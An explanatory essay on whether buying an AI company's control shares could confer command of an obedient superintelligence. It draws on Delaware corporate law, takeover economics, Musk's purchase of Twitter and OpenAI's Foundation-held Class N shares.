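# Tradable shares and the command of a superintelligence

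## How a share of stock could give command of a superintelligence

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally carries a claim on part of the company's profits and a vote in the election of its directors. Most shares are for sale, and investors have long taken over railways, oil companies and newspapers by buying enough of them. An AI company could in principle be taken over the same way. If the company had built an AI much more capable than any person, and the AI followed its owner's orders, whoever bought enough votes might gain the right to give those orders. How far this is true depends on the terms of the particular shares, the law, and what many other people would do when a new owner took charge.

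An *obedient superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than people that does what its authorised commander tells it. Nobody has built one, and AI safety researchers have not settled whether anybody can or whether it would stay obedient. Assuming it does obey, the remaining question is whose orders it follows. *Command* is the recognised authority to instruct such an AI and to change who may instruct it. An engineer who types instructions into the system does not have command if a superior can revoke the engineer's access.

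### From the shareholder to the AI

Company law differs from place to place, but Delaware's matters a great deal here because OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated there. A Delaware company is formed when someone files a *charter* (a "certificate of incorporation") with the state, under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation*. The charter fixes what kinds of share the company may issue, and it can replace many of the law's default rules.

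Shareholders elect the *board*, the group of directors with legal authority over the company. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, the company holds a meeting every year to elect directors. Each share has one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and by default the candidates with the most votes win. If directors who fear the result don't call the meeting, any shareholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order one once it is thirty days overdue. Whatever shares are represented at that meeting are enough to make it valid.

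A buyer may need well under half of the votes to win control of the board, because many shareholders do not vote. If holders of 60% of the votes take part and two full slates of candidates compete, any bloc above 30% wins every seat. By default, a meeting is valid when a majority of the voting shares take part, so at the lowest valid turnout a little over 25% would be enough. Investors use the term *working control* for enough votes to win ordinary shareholder ballots in practice, which is often less than half. The share needed can rise in a fight over the board, which tends to bring out holders who ignore quieter elections.

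Removing directors between elections is harder than replacing them at one. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* requires a majority of all the shares entitled to vote, whether or not their holders take part. A company may also divide its directors into as many as three groups, with one group up for election each year. Shareholders can then remove a director early only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the charter allows removal without cause. With nine directors in three equal groups, a buyer who wins every contest holds three seats after the first annual meeting and gains a majority only after the second, a year later, which is a long time in AI development.

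The board in turn chooses the *officers*, either directly or by a method set out in the bylaws (the company's internal rules). The officers are the chief executive and other senior managers who run the company from day to day. A board that can appoint a chief executive can ordinarily also dismiss one.

A company's "business and affairs" fall under the direction of its board, and the trained model and the computers it runs on are assets like any others. These parts of the Delaware Code contain no separate rule on who may instruct a company's AI. In practice the officers would decide which employees hold the access keys, whose instructions the system treats as binding, and who must approve changes to those settings. A new chief executive would take over these decisions, and a new board could also choose to make them itself.

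### Getting the votes

Shares are easiest to buy when they have a *listing*, meaning they can be traded on a stock exchange. To buy shares in an unlisted company, an investor has to find a holder willing to sell and often needs the company's consent.

As of December 2026, an investor with an ordinary brokerage account can buy shares in most of the leading American AI developers or their parent companies. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has been listed for two decades, and Microsoft and Meta, which also build models, are listed too. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and now the owner of the AI developer xAI, raised a record $75 billion when it went public in June, and Anthropic then broke that record by raising $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Anthropic began trading on 19 November (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above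 IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). OpenAI is preparing to follow, having filed confidential paperwork in June, when it had not yet decided on timing (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

Buying quietly on the exchange is slow, and a large buyer pushes up the price. The usual alternative is a *tender offer*, a public offer to buy shares directly from their holders on fixed terms, generally above the market price. Each holder decides individually whether to accept. The bidder can set a minimum number of shares. In an example the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives investors under the heading *Tender offer*, a bidder who has asked for at least five million shares doesn't have to buy any if holders offer only four million. This protects the bidder from paying a high price for a stake too small to give control.

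A challenger can also seek shareholders' votes without buying their shares. A shareholder who does not attend a meeting can authorise somebody else to vote on their behalf, which is called giving a *proxy*. In a *proxy contest*, a challenger nominates rival directors and asks the other shareholders for their proxies. Shareholders who voted by proxy used to have less choice than those at the meeting, who could pick some candidates from each side. The SEC's *Universal Proxy* (2021) gave proxy voters the same choice by putting all the candidates on one card, which makes it easier for a challenger to win one or two board seats.

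Bidders combine these methods. Warner Bros. Discovery had agreed to a deal with Netflix when Paramount Skydance announced a competing offer and threatened a proxy contest at Warner's 2026 annual meeting. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026), Netflix switched to an all-cash offer, a hedge fund reportedly considered its own proxy contest, Paramount raised its price, and Netflix withdrew. Warner's shareholders approved the Paramount deal in April. It is hard to tell how much the threat to the board contributed compared with the extra money.

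### Profits without votes, and votes without profits

So far each share has carried one vote and an equal part of the profits, an arrangement called *one share, one vote*. But a company can separate votes from profits. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* permits several *share classes*, which are groups of shares with their own rights, and a class may have full, limited or no voting rights.

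| Kind of share | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary share | One equal slice | One |
| Founder's share with extra votes | One equal slice | Often ten |
| Non-voting share | One equal slice | None |
| Preferred share | A set dividend, which the company pays before any other | Often none, or only on certain matters |
| Special share for choosing directors | Little or none | The right to elect one or more directors |

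A company has a *dual-class structure* if some of its shares carry more votes than others with the same claim on profits. Facebook and Google gave their founders shares with ten votes each and sold shares with one vote or none to the public, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* notes. If a founder holds a fraction *f* of all the shares, each with ten votes, and everybody else's shares have one, the founder's part of the vote is 10*f* / (1 + 9*f*). This exceeds one half when *f* exceeds one eleventh, or about 9.1%. With a fifth of the shares, the founder has 71% of the votes, so a buyer who acquired every other share would have a claim on four fifths of the profits but would still be outvoted in every election.

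The more exact term is therefore *control shares*, meaning the shares whose votes decide who sits on the board, whatever their claim on profits. A buyer who wants command of the superintelligence has to get these shares.

The buyer also cannot easily vote away a founder's privileges. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, the charter amendment needed to remove them requires a board resolution and then approval by a majority of all the voting shares. If an amendment would harm the rights of one class of shares, a majority of that class must also approve it, so this change would need the consent of the founder's class.

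OpenAI and Anthropic are also *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose and with the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* gives outsiders no means of enforcing this balance. Directors owe the beneficiaries no duty on account of the stated purpose. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A judge would also accept any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. The form lets directors turn down profit for the sake of the mission, but it does not change who elects them.

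### Manne's market for corporate control

The theory of this trade comes from the American legal scholar Henry Manne. In *Mergers and the market for corporate control* (1965, reprinted in an anthology as Manne, 2009), he argued that control of a company is a valuable asset in itself, apart from any monopoly or cost savings a merger might bring, and that people actively buy and sell it. The *market for corporate control* is the buying and selling of enough votes to replace a company's directors and managers.

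Manne was responding to a worry from the 1930s, when Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described large companies owned by thousands of scattered shareholders but controlled by managers. Scholars came to treat these shareholders as "chumps" (McChesney 1999, *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control*) whom managers could exploit more or less at will. Manne thought the share price protected them. Suppose lazy management has left a share trading at $60 when better managers could make it worth $100. An outsider can offer $75, take control and replace the managers. The old shareholders gain $15 a share, and the outsider gains $25 if the share reaches $100. Worse management widens the gap and makes a bid more attractive, so managers have a reason to run the company well even before a bidder appears. Manne thought the main beneficiaries were small shareholders, whom he described as "those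 least conscious of it".

The argument depends on share prices following the quality of management fairly closely, a premise Manne did not test. McChesney thinks later research in finance largely bore it out, but notes that Manne never specified what the better managers would do differently. But *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of empirical work on mergers, finds that the market for corporate control "produces no meaningful benefits at all". A bid can also be profitable without any improvement in management. If a new owner breaks understandings with employees and suppliers, money moves from them to the shareholders, and the share price rises just as it would if the company had become more productive.

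The two sides disagree about whether the trade does any good, but neither doubts that control changes hands for money, which is what matters for buying command of a superintelligence.

### When the asset is command

Manne's bidder makes money through the shares, so the other shareholders gain too. Control can also bring *private benefits*, which go only to the controller. In an ordinary company these might be a generous salary, contracts for a relative's firm, or the pleasure of owning a newspaper. Private benefits help explain the *control premium*, the extra amount buyers pay for shares that bring control.

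Command of a superintelligence would be a much larger private benefit than usual, and it could change who wins the bidding for a company. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and two bidders each want half the shares. The first would manage it well and raise its value to $130 billion, so that bidder can pay up to $65 billion for the half. The second would neglect the business and let its value fall to $80 billion, but values having the AI for personal ends at $60 billion. The second bidder can therefore pay up to $100 billion, $40 billion for the shares and $60 billion for the AI, and wins. The shareholders who sell make a large gain, but the half that the others keep falls in value from $50 billion to $40 billion.

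This sum leaves out people who hold no shares, yet the buyer gets power over them, perhaps over their jobs or their governments, depending on what the AI can do and what the buyer wants. Ordinary companies harm outsiders too, and outsiders rely on courts, regulators and elections to restrain them. Someone commanding a superintelligence might outmanoeuvre all three. There is also little reason to expect the sellers to protect everyone else. A retired teacher with forty shares may dread the bidder's plans and still sell, because forty shares will not decide the outcome and selling earns the premium.

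The discipline Manne described also assumes that another bid is always possible. When a controller runs an ordinary company badly, the share price falls and a rival bids for control. But someone who bought command of a superintelligence could use it to prevent any further bids, which would end the market for control after that one purchase.

### Where the chain can break

Winning the votes might still not give a buyer command of the AI. A charter term, a court or a regulator may first keep the buyer from acquiring the shares, voting them or seating the new directors. The state can forbid the sale, take over the system or give its own orders at any point. The staff who keep the AI running may resign or refuse to hand over access, and the suppliers of chips, electricity and data centres may cut the company off. After the vote, the AI's authorised commander may also still be the chief executive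 whom the new board intends to dismiss, and an obedient AI will follow that person's orders until somebody changes the setting.

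## The purchase of Twitter: how a buyer takes over a company with one vote per share

In 2022 Elon Musk bought Twitter, the social media company, for about $44 billion. Twitter was a listed Delaware company in which every share carried one vote and no shareholder had control, which made it about the easiest kind of large company to buy. Musk took charge less than seven months after disclosing his first stake. A buyer of an AI company with ordinary shares would go through much the same steps, though Twitter did not develop the kind of AI at issue here.

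### From a 9% stake to an offer

Musk began buying Twitter shares in January 2022 and disclosed a stake of about 9.2% on 4 April. American law requires investors to report a stake soon after it passes 5%, and in 2025 the SEC sued Musk, alleging that he had missed the deadline. Reporting late saves a buyer money because the share price tends to jump once other investors learn that someone is building a large stake.

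Twitter's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2022), the document the company sent shareholders before they voted on the sale, contains a day-by-day account of the negotiations. In late March Musk told directors that he might join the board, take the company private or start a competitor. The board offered him a seat. He refused to limit his public statements about Twitter, but he agreed to hold no more than 14.9% of the shares while he was a director and for 90 days afterwards. On 9 April, before the appointment took effect, he said he would bid for the whole company instead of joining the board, so the cap never applied.

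On 13 April, Musk offered $54.20 in cash for every share. This was 38% above the price on the last trading day before he disclosed his stake, and 54% above the price on the day before he began investing in Twitter. He wrote that free speech was "a societal imperative" and that Twitter could not serve it in its current form. He called the offer his best and final one.

### How the poison pill worked

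Two days later the board adopted a *poison pill*, formally a shareholder rights plan, which lets every shareholder except an unwelcome buyer purchase new shares at half price. Frier (2022) reported in *Twitter adopts 'poison pill' defense to ward off hostile bid* that the rights would come into force if anyone acquired 15% of the stock without the board's approval, and that the plan would last one year. Each right would then let its holder buy $420 worth of shares for $210, but the buyer's own rights would be void.

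Suppose a company has 100 shares trading at $50 and a buyer holds 15 of them. The rights attached to each of the other 85 shares entitle its holder to buy 8.4 new ones, since $420 worth of stock at $50 a share is 8.4 shares. If everybody uses their rights, the company issues 714 new shares and the buyer's part of the vote falls from 15% to 1.8%. The company was worth $5,000 and has taken in $17,850 of new cash, so each of its 814 shares is now worth about $28, and the value of the buyer's holding has fallen from $750 to about $421.

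A buyer who makes this calculation stops at 14.9%. *Poison Pills* (2022), a post on a website for deal lawyers, called Twitter's plan "plain vanilla" and noted that it gave the board a "last look" of ten business days after a bidder crossed the threshold.

A poison pill does not prevent a proxy contest, and newly elected directors can cancel it. But Twitter elected its directors in groups, in different years, and the seat it had offered Musk ran until 2024. A hostile buyer would probably have had to win board elections at two annual meetings while holding less than 15% of the shares, so persuading the existing board was quicker.

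### Why the board agreed to sell

The directors' main doubt was whether Musk had the money. On 21 April he disclosed commitments of $46.5 billion: $13 billion in bank loans, a $12.5 billion *margin loan* (a loan secured on shares), and $21 billion that he would provide himself. Fortune (2022) reported that this made the board "warm to the offer". Twitter's largest institutional shareholders had told directors that the company had failed to carry out its plans, and urged them to take the bid seriously. Nobody else made a proposal. The directors also worried that Musk would make a tender offer directly to the shareholders, without a contract that committed him to buying the company or to paying $54.20 a share.

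Musk and Twitter signed the merger agreement on 25 April, ten days after Twitter's board adopted the poison pill. In May Musk dropped the margin loan and raised the equity commitment to $33.5 billion, part of which other investors could supply.

The deal was a *merger*. Twitter would combine with a company that Musk owned, and each remaining share would become a right to $54.20 in cash, even if its holder voted against the deal. Approval required a majority of all 765 million shares, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. Low turnout therefore makes a merger harder to approve, although it makes directors easier to elect. Musk's 9.5% and the directors' 0.2% counted towards the majority, so the deal needed votes from another 40.2% of the shares.

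### The attempt to withdraw, and what followed

Musk then tried to back out of the deal. His lawyers argued that Twitter had understated its number of fake accounts, which it put at under 5% of the daily users it could show advertisements to, and on 8 July they sent a notice ending the agreement. Twitter sued four days later in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Its lawyers had negotiated the right to make Musk complete the purchase. A weaker contract might have let him pay a fee and leave. The court scheduled a five-day trial for October. Shareholders approved the merger on 13 September, in early October Musk offered to buy at the original price, and the sale closed on 27 October.

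Musk dismissed the chief executive, the finance chief and the head of legal and policy affairs that same day. The old directors lost their seats in the merger, and Musk became the only director. Dividing directors into groups can delay a hostile buyer for a year or more, but it made no difference once the board had agreed to a merger. About a week later the company laid off roughly half of its 7,500 employees. In November it began selling the badges that had marked verified accounts, and it restored Donald Trump's account after Musk polled users about it.

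Hundreds more employees resigned that month when Musk told them to commit to long hours or leave, but the service kept running. This is some evidence against relying on staff to restrain a new owner. An AI developer may depend more heavily on a few researchers than Twitter did on its engineers, but an obedient superintelligence could do much of the work of those who leave.

Twitter became X in 2023. Musk's AI company, xAI, bought it in March 2025 for $33 billion, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 for $250 billion. Musk controlled both sides of each deal, so these prices are weak evidence of what the platform was worth. Investors can again buy shares in the platform's owner, now SpaceX, but Musk's shares carry ten votes each.

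### Why small shareholders hold out for more

Twitter's shareholders received 38% more than the recent market price. Henry Manne's theory suggests that a bidder could have offered them much less. In the earlier example, lazy management has left a share at $60, better managers could make it worth $100, and an outsider offers $75. In *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, Grossman and Hart (1980) showed why this bid may fail.

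A shareholder with forty shares who believes that the bid will succeed can sell them for $75 each or keep them until the new managers have done their work, when they will be worth $100 each. Forty shares will not decide the outcome, so the shareholder keeps them. If everybody reasons this way, nobody sells and the bid fails, even though all of them would have gained from it. This is called the *free-rider problem*, because each shareholder wants the benefit of the takeover without giving up any of it to the bidder. To succeed, the bidder has to offer $100 a share, which leaves no profit on the shares and a loss after paying lawyers and banks.

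An activist investor who buys a small stake and pays for a campaign to improve the company has to share the gain with every passive holder. *Activism and Takeovers* describes this and the takeover bidder's problem as two forms of the same free riding. Buying more shares before making the improvement doesn't solve the activist's problem, because sellers ask for a price that includes the expected gain.

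Later work has qualified this result. Holmstrom and Nalebuff (1992), in *To The Raider Goes The Surplus*, found that a bidder may keep a significant part of the gain when shareholdings are large and unequal. *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* gives conditions under which a bid below Grossman and Hart's minimum can succeed. A bidder can also buy a stake at the old price before announcing anything, as Musk did.

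The merger removed much of the difficulty, because a Twitter shareholder who voted no could not keep the share and benefit from whatever Musk made of the company. They could ask a Delaware judge to set a "fair value", but the law required the judge to exclude any value that came from the merger. Shareholders were therefore choosing between $54.20 a share for everybody and no deal, and anyone who thought $54.20 was more than a share would be worth under the existing managers had good reason to vote yes. Amihud, Sundaram and Kahan analyse a takeover procedure that deals with free riding, and note that it closely resembles American practice.

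Where free riding does discourage takeovers, it affects some buyers much more than others. Burkart and Lee (2007) point out in *The One Share - One Vote Debate*, a survey of the theory, that a bidder who earns nothing on the shares will go ahead only with some private source of gain. A buyer who only wants to manage an AI company better may therefore find the bid unprofitable, while a buyer who wants command of the AI doesn't need to profit from the shares.

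### When a harmful takeover pays

Suppose that all the claims on a company's profits are worth *V* under its present managers and would be worth a smaller amount, *W*, under the buyer. The buyer expects private benefits worth *Z* and has to purchase a fraction *a* of the profit claims to win control, at a price based on *V*. The buyer pays *aV* and receives claims worth *aW*, together with the private benefits. The purchase leaves the buyer better off if

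*Z* + *aW* − *aV* > 0, or *Z* > *a*(*V* − *W*).

Grossman and Hart (1987) derived this condition in *One Share/One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control*. For example, an AI company might be worth $2 trillion now but $1.7 trillion under the buyer.

| Part of the profit claims the buyer must purchase | Price at *V* | Private benefits needed | Loss to the other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (*a* = 1) | $2,000bn | More than $300bn | None |
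| Half (*a* = 0.5) | $1,000bn | More than $150bn | $150bn |
| A tenth (*a* = 0.1) | $200bn | More than $30bn | $270bn |

The fall in value is $300 billion in every row. The smaller the purchase, the more of that loss the remaining shareholders bear rather than the buyer.

Buyers usually pay a premium, which makes control more expensive. If the premium is a fraction *p* of the old price, the condition becomes *Z* > *a*(*V* − *W*) + *apV*. At the 38% premium paid for Twitter, a buyer of the whole company would need private benefits of more than $1,060 billion, and a buyer of a tenth would need more than $106 billion.

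Under one share, one vote with majority rule, *a* is one half if the buyer needs an absolute majority. A company can lower it by attaching the votes to a small part of the profit claims. In an extreme example from Grossman and Hart, a company is worth 100 under its managers and would be worth 3 under a buyer whose private benefits are 1. With one share, one vote, the buyer would pay about 50 for a controlling half and receive only 2.5. If all the votes instead belong to a class of shares with 1% of the profits, that class is worth 1 under the managers, and the buyer can bid 1.01 for it. The buyer then receives 1.03 from the private benefits and the shares, a small profit from a takeover that destroys 97% of the company's value.

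Harris and Raviv (1989), in *The Design of Securities*, likewise found that private benefits can lead people to seek control even when they will reduce the company's value, and that a single class of voting shares is the best protection. Earlier, in *Corporate Governance* (1988), they worked out when one share, one vote with majority rule is best for society, and added that a founder free to choose would prefer to sell the votes and the profits as separate securities.

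Another of Grossman and Hart's examples suggests why. A buyer would make a company worth 100 and gain 1.1 privately, while the present managers keep it at 10 and gain 1 privately. If each vote is tied to a share of the profits, the managers can't come close to matching the buyer's offer, and shareholders receive 100. If votes are sold separately, the two sides value them almost equally, and their bidding raises the shareholders' total to 101. A company could earn much more by auctioning the command of a superintelligence in this way, and its first shareholders would keep the money.

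The condition assumes that somebody makes the buyer pay at least *V*. In Grossman and Hart's model, that somebody is an *arbitrageur*, an investor with no private use for control who will make a rival offer to stop the shares losing value. Without such a rival, or a board with a pill, shareholders may sell for less. Suppose a share is worth $100 now and will be worth $85 under the buyer, who offers $90. A shareholder who expects the bid to succeed would rather have $90 than $85, so everybody may sell, although they would be better off if they all refused. Burkart and Lee call this the pressure to tender, and it allows a harmful buyer to pay less than *aV*.

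If the company's charter or the law requires a bidder to purchase every share, *a* rises to 1 and shareholders are safer. But requiring nearly all of the votes for control also helps bad managers stay. In an example from Grossman and Hart, a buyer would raise a company's value from 50 to 55 and gain private benefits of 9 from control, compared with 2 for the current managers. If control takes 90% of the votes, the managers need to buy only a tenth of them to block the bid. Because they can spend their 2 on just that tenth, they can offer a price per share that values the whole company at 70, while the buyer can offer only 65. If control takes a simple majority, the buyer can offer 73 and the managers 54.

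Grossman and Hart also reported that tender offers that reduced a company's value were "virtually nonexistent" in the 1980s. They thought the law was one reason, since shareholders who had not sold could demand a fair price or sue a controller who exploited them. These remedies protect shareholders, and they work only as long as a court can make the controller obey.

### Needing less than half

Low turnout can reduce *a* even when every share has one vote. The earlier arithmetic counted everybody who voted, including the buyer. But a buyer who has paid for a large stake will certainly vote it, so turnout among the other shareholders is a more useful measure.

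Suppose the buyer holds a fraction *b* of the votes, a fraction *r* of the other votes are cast, and the buyer's candidates win a fraction *s* of those. In a contest between two full slates, the buyer wins when *b* exceeds *k* / (1 + *k*), where *k* = *r*(1 − 2*s*). The turnouts below are assumptions chosen to show the effect.

| Turnout among other shareholders | Stake needed with no outside support | Stake needed with 30% of the other votes cast |
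|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44.4% | 24.2% |
| 60% | 37.5% | 19.4% |
| 40% | 28.6% | 13.8% |

For the $2,000 billion company, a 37.5% stake lowers the private benefits needed from $150 billion to about $113 billion, before any premium. A 19.4% stake lowers them to about $58 billion.

A pill set at 15% rules out most of the stakes in the table, but it does not stop a buyer who can win over enough other shareholders. If 60% of the other shares are voted, a buyer holding 14.9% needs a little over 35% of those votes. Shareholders would presumably not give that much support if they understood that the buyer would reduce the company's value, so such a buyer would have to hide the plan or promise them something.

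Even at full turnout, a large holder facing many small ones has more influence than the size of its stake suggests. Aminadav and Papaioannou (2016), in *Corporate Control around the World*, measured voting power in more than 40,000 listed firms using the Shapley-Shubik index. If shareholders join a coalition one by one in random order, a holder's index is the share of orderings in which that holder turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A holder with 30% does this in about 43% of orderings if everyone else has a tiny stake.

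Working control is less secure than owning the company, because shareholders who didn't vote one year may vote out the buyer's directors the next. This matters less if one year in charge of a superintelligence is long enough for the buyer to prevent another election.

### What buyers have paid for control

Nobody can observe *Z* directly, but economists have estimated it from the control premium, which is the gap between the price per share of a large, controlling block and the price on the exchange. Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* explains that this gap reflects benefits only the controller enjoys, because any investor can get the same dividends by buying shares on the exchange.

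Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private benefits of control*, applied this method to 393 sales of controlling blocks in 39 countries. On average, control was worth 14% of the value of a company's shares, and country averages ranged from −4% to +65%. A negative figure means buyers paid less than the market price. Control was worth more in countries with less developed capital markets and more concentrated ownership.

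For the $2,000 billion company, 14% is $280 billion. That is slightly less than the $300 billion a harmful buyer would need when buying every share at *V*, but well above the $150 billion needed when buying half. So even ordinary private benefits could make a harmful takeover profitable if the buyer had to buy only half of the shares, at no premium.

The 14% figure doesn't measure the value of command, though. The buyers in Dyck and Zingales's sample paid for what a controller could take out of an ordinary company under the laws of the time, and a buyer who bargains well pays for only part of that. The figure also isn't comparable with the 38% premium at Twitter, which Musk paid over the share price before his stake became public. That kind of premium may include improvements that shareholders expect, as well as private benefits to the buyer.

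### Whether the highest bidder makes the best commander

Someone who can run a company better can usually afford to pay more for it, which is a reasonable argument for letting control go to the highest bidder. Burkart and Lee show that under one share, one vote, a bidding contest gives control to the bidder with the largest total of share value and private benefits, an outcome they call socially optimal.

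The total includes only the shareholders and the bidders. In the AI company example, if the present managers get no private benefits and the buyer's are worth $400 billion, the total is $2,100 billion under the buyer and $2,000 billion now, so the buyer wins. If the takeover harms people outside the company by more than $100 billion, the world is worse off, but the people harmed have no say in the price.

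Bids for command of a superintelligence may also rise with the harm it could do, because the power to ruin a competitor or swing an election is worth money to a buyer for its effect on other people. A very high bid could therefore be a warning, but nobody can tell from the price alone what kind of buyer is bidding. Someone who wanted the AI to cure diseases might value command just as highly, and Musk gave free speech as his reason for buying Twitter.

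A more basic difficulty with relying on shares to keep harmful buyers out is that buyers can lose no more on the shares than they paid for them. Since *a* cannot exceed 1 and *W* cannot fall below zero, *a*(*V* − *W*) is never more than *V*. A buyer who valued command at $3,000 billion could purchase the whole company for $2,000 billion, let the business become worthless, and still be $1,000 billion better off. Grossman and Hart's case for one share, one vote assumes that private benefits are usually small, because managers have legal duties and minority shareholders have remedies. But the value of commanding a superintelligence has no obvious upper limit, especially for someone who hopes to use it to escape those duties.

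The sellers might not get much of this value. An arbitrageur who wants only profits will not bid above *V*, so the price rises much higher only if someone else also wants command or if a board holds out for more. Otherwise the buyer pays roughly what the profits are worth and almost nothing extra for command of the AI.

### Whether anyone could pay

One reply is that nobody has $2,000 billion. However much a buyer wants command, they need money to bid, and lenders want security that they can sell. Lenders can take shares as security but can hardly repossess command. If they know that the buyer will reduce the company's value, they should lend no more than *aW*, the value of the purchased shares afterwards. The buyer must then find at least *a*(*V* − *W*) elsewhere, which is $300 billion, $150 billion or $30 billion in the three cases above. The private benefits have to exceed the same amount.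 Burkart, Gromb and colleagues (2011) make a related point in *Legal Investor Protection and Takeovers*, that laws limiting private benefits increase a buyer's capacity to raise money.

Real lenders are more cautious than this. Banks were to supply $13 billion of the $46.5 billion for Twitter, or 28%. If banks lent the same share, the buyer of a $2,000 billion company would need about $1,440 billion from other sources, and the buyer of half the company would need $720 billion. Even the smaller sum is several times what any company has raised by going public. No private buyer today seems able to fund a hostile cash offer for every share of such a company.

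But a company can also pay with its own shares, as xAI did when it bought X and SpaceX did when it bought xAI for $250 billion. If its share price is high enough, it can make a very large purchase without borrowing. Working control costs less than full ownership, and a proxy contest costs even less. A buyer may also buy early, before other investors understand what the company's AI can do and *V* rises to match. And several investors can pool their money, as Musk and his partners did in their 2025 bid for OpenAI.

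## The 2025 bid for OpenAI and the shares that now control it

In February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The nonprofit's board rejected the offer within days. OpenAI has since changed its structure, and the nonprofit now controls the company through a class of stock that only it holds. Someone who wanted command of an OpenAI superintelligence would have to deal with the nonprofit, however many ordinary shares they bought.

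### What Musk's group tried to buy

OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity. Donations did not cover the cost of its research, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and pay staff partly in equity. The charity's board kept control of the subsidiary. Investors accepted profit caps of up to 100 times their investment, and the charity was to receive everything above the caps.

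The charity's ordinary stake in the business was about 2%, according to a 2023 press report cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which was written by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring. At investors' October 2024 valuation of OpenAI, $157 billion, that stake was worth about $3 billion. So nearly all of the $97.4 billion offered was for control and for the profits above the caps, although the offer did not price the two separately.

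Musk's group could not use the methods that had worked at Twitter. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, as the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and typically only a director or the state's attorney general can sue to enforce them. OpenAI's directors also chose their own successors, so the group had no one to make a tender offer to and no annual election to contest. It could only ask the board to sell the charity's assets, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge a sale that harmed the charity's purpose.

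The board refused unanimously. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale and called the bid Musk's attempt to disrupt a competitor. Musk owned xAI, a direct rival, and was already suing OpenAI. Twitter's directors had feared that he would take his offer directly to the shareholders, but OpenAI's directors had no such worry and no shareholders expecting the best price. The directors might also have lost their positions in a sale, so the refusal doesn't prove that they were thinking only of the mission.

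### How the bid affected the price of control

When the offer arrived, OpenAI was planning to end the charity's control. The charity would become a minority shareholder that made grants, and it was supposed to receive fair value for what it gave up. In January 2025 the press reported that this might be about $30 billion in shares. Musk's group was offering $97.4 billion for the same assets and had promised to match any higher bid, so the board would have found it hard to explain why the charity should accept $30 billion.

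One reply is that a rival's bid is poor evidence of fair value. Musk might have been willing to pay extra for the private benefit of directing or stopping OpenAI's research. He might also have expected to lose, in which case he could name a high price at little risk.

But $97.4 billion could also have been too low. Buyers typically pay a premium of 20% to 30% of a company's value for control, and sometimes as much as 70%. Investors were then discussing a $300 billion valuation for OpenAI, which would make control alone worth between $60 billion and $210 billion. Encode, an advocacy group, argued in a court brief that the charity should not sell control at any price. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI expected people to build it only once and thought that money might matter much less afterwards.

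OpenAI dropped the plan to end the charity's control in May 2025, under pressure from the two attorneys general. In October the charity received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and kept control. Musk's bid may have helped the charity get this stake, but press reports in October 2024 had already put the planned stake at 25% or more, worth $37.5 billion at the time. Most of the later increase in its dollar value came from OpenAI's higher valuation. The two prices also aren't directly comparable, because Musk's group wanted both control and the profits above the caps, while the charity gave up only those profits in exchange for its new shares.

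### Who owns OpenAI and who appoints its board

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed its *recapitalisation*, a reorganisation of its shares and the rights attached to them. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the holdings at that date.

| Holder | Claim on profits | Power to appoint directors |
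|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | All of them |
| Microsoft | About 27% | None |
| Employees, former employees and other investors | 47% | None |

The last group includes MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi. The Foundation also has a *warrant*, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

These percentages have probably fallen since. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake is now 22.3%, as Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated. By the same arithmetic, Microsoft would hold about 23% if it bought none of the new shares.

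Dilution does not affect the Foundation's control, which comes from separate shares called *Class N* stock. These are control shares in a nearly pure form. Their holder has the sole right to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. The Foundation is thus a *mission guardian*, a body not chosen by investors that can override them for the sake of a company's stated mission. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but those carry no votes at all.)

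Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it

- changes its mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- agrees to a sale of the company or of material assets;
- issues more Class N stock, or creates other shares that vote on directors;
- changes its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

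This blocks most ways to bypass the Foundation. For example, an investor could not persuade the company to issue a new class of voting shares and then buy them.

Under an exception to the rule on new voting shares, the company may authorise more *Class B* stock, and may issue it to pay for an acquisition, without asking the Foundation. How much this matters depends on how many votes Class B shares carry, and the memorandum does not define Class B.

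The other shareholders' only power over the board is to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, removal takes a two-thirds vote of the shareholders, and the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, a buyer would need about 90% of everybody else's shares to remove a director, or about 86% if the Foundation's stake is now 22.3%.

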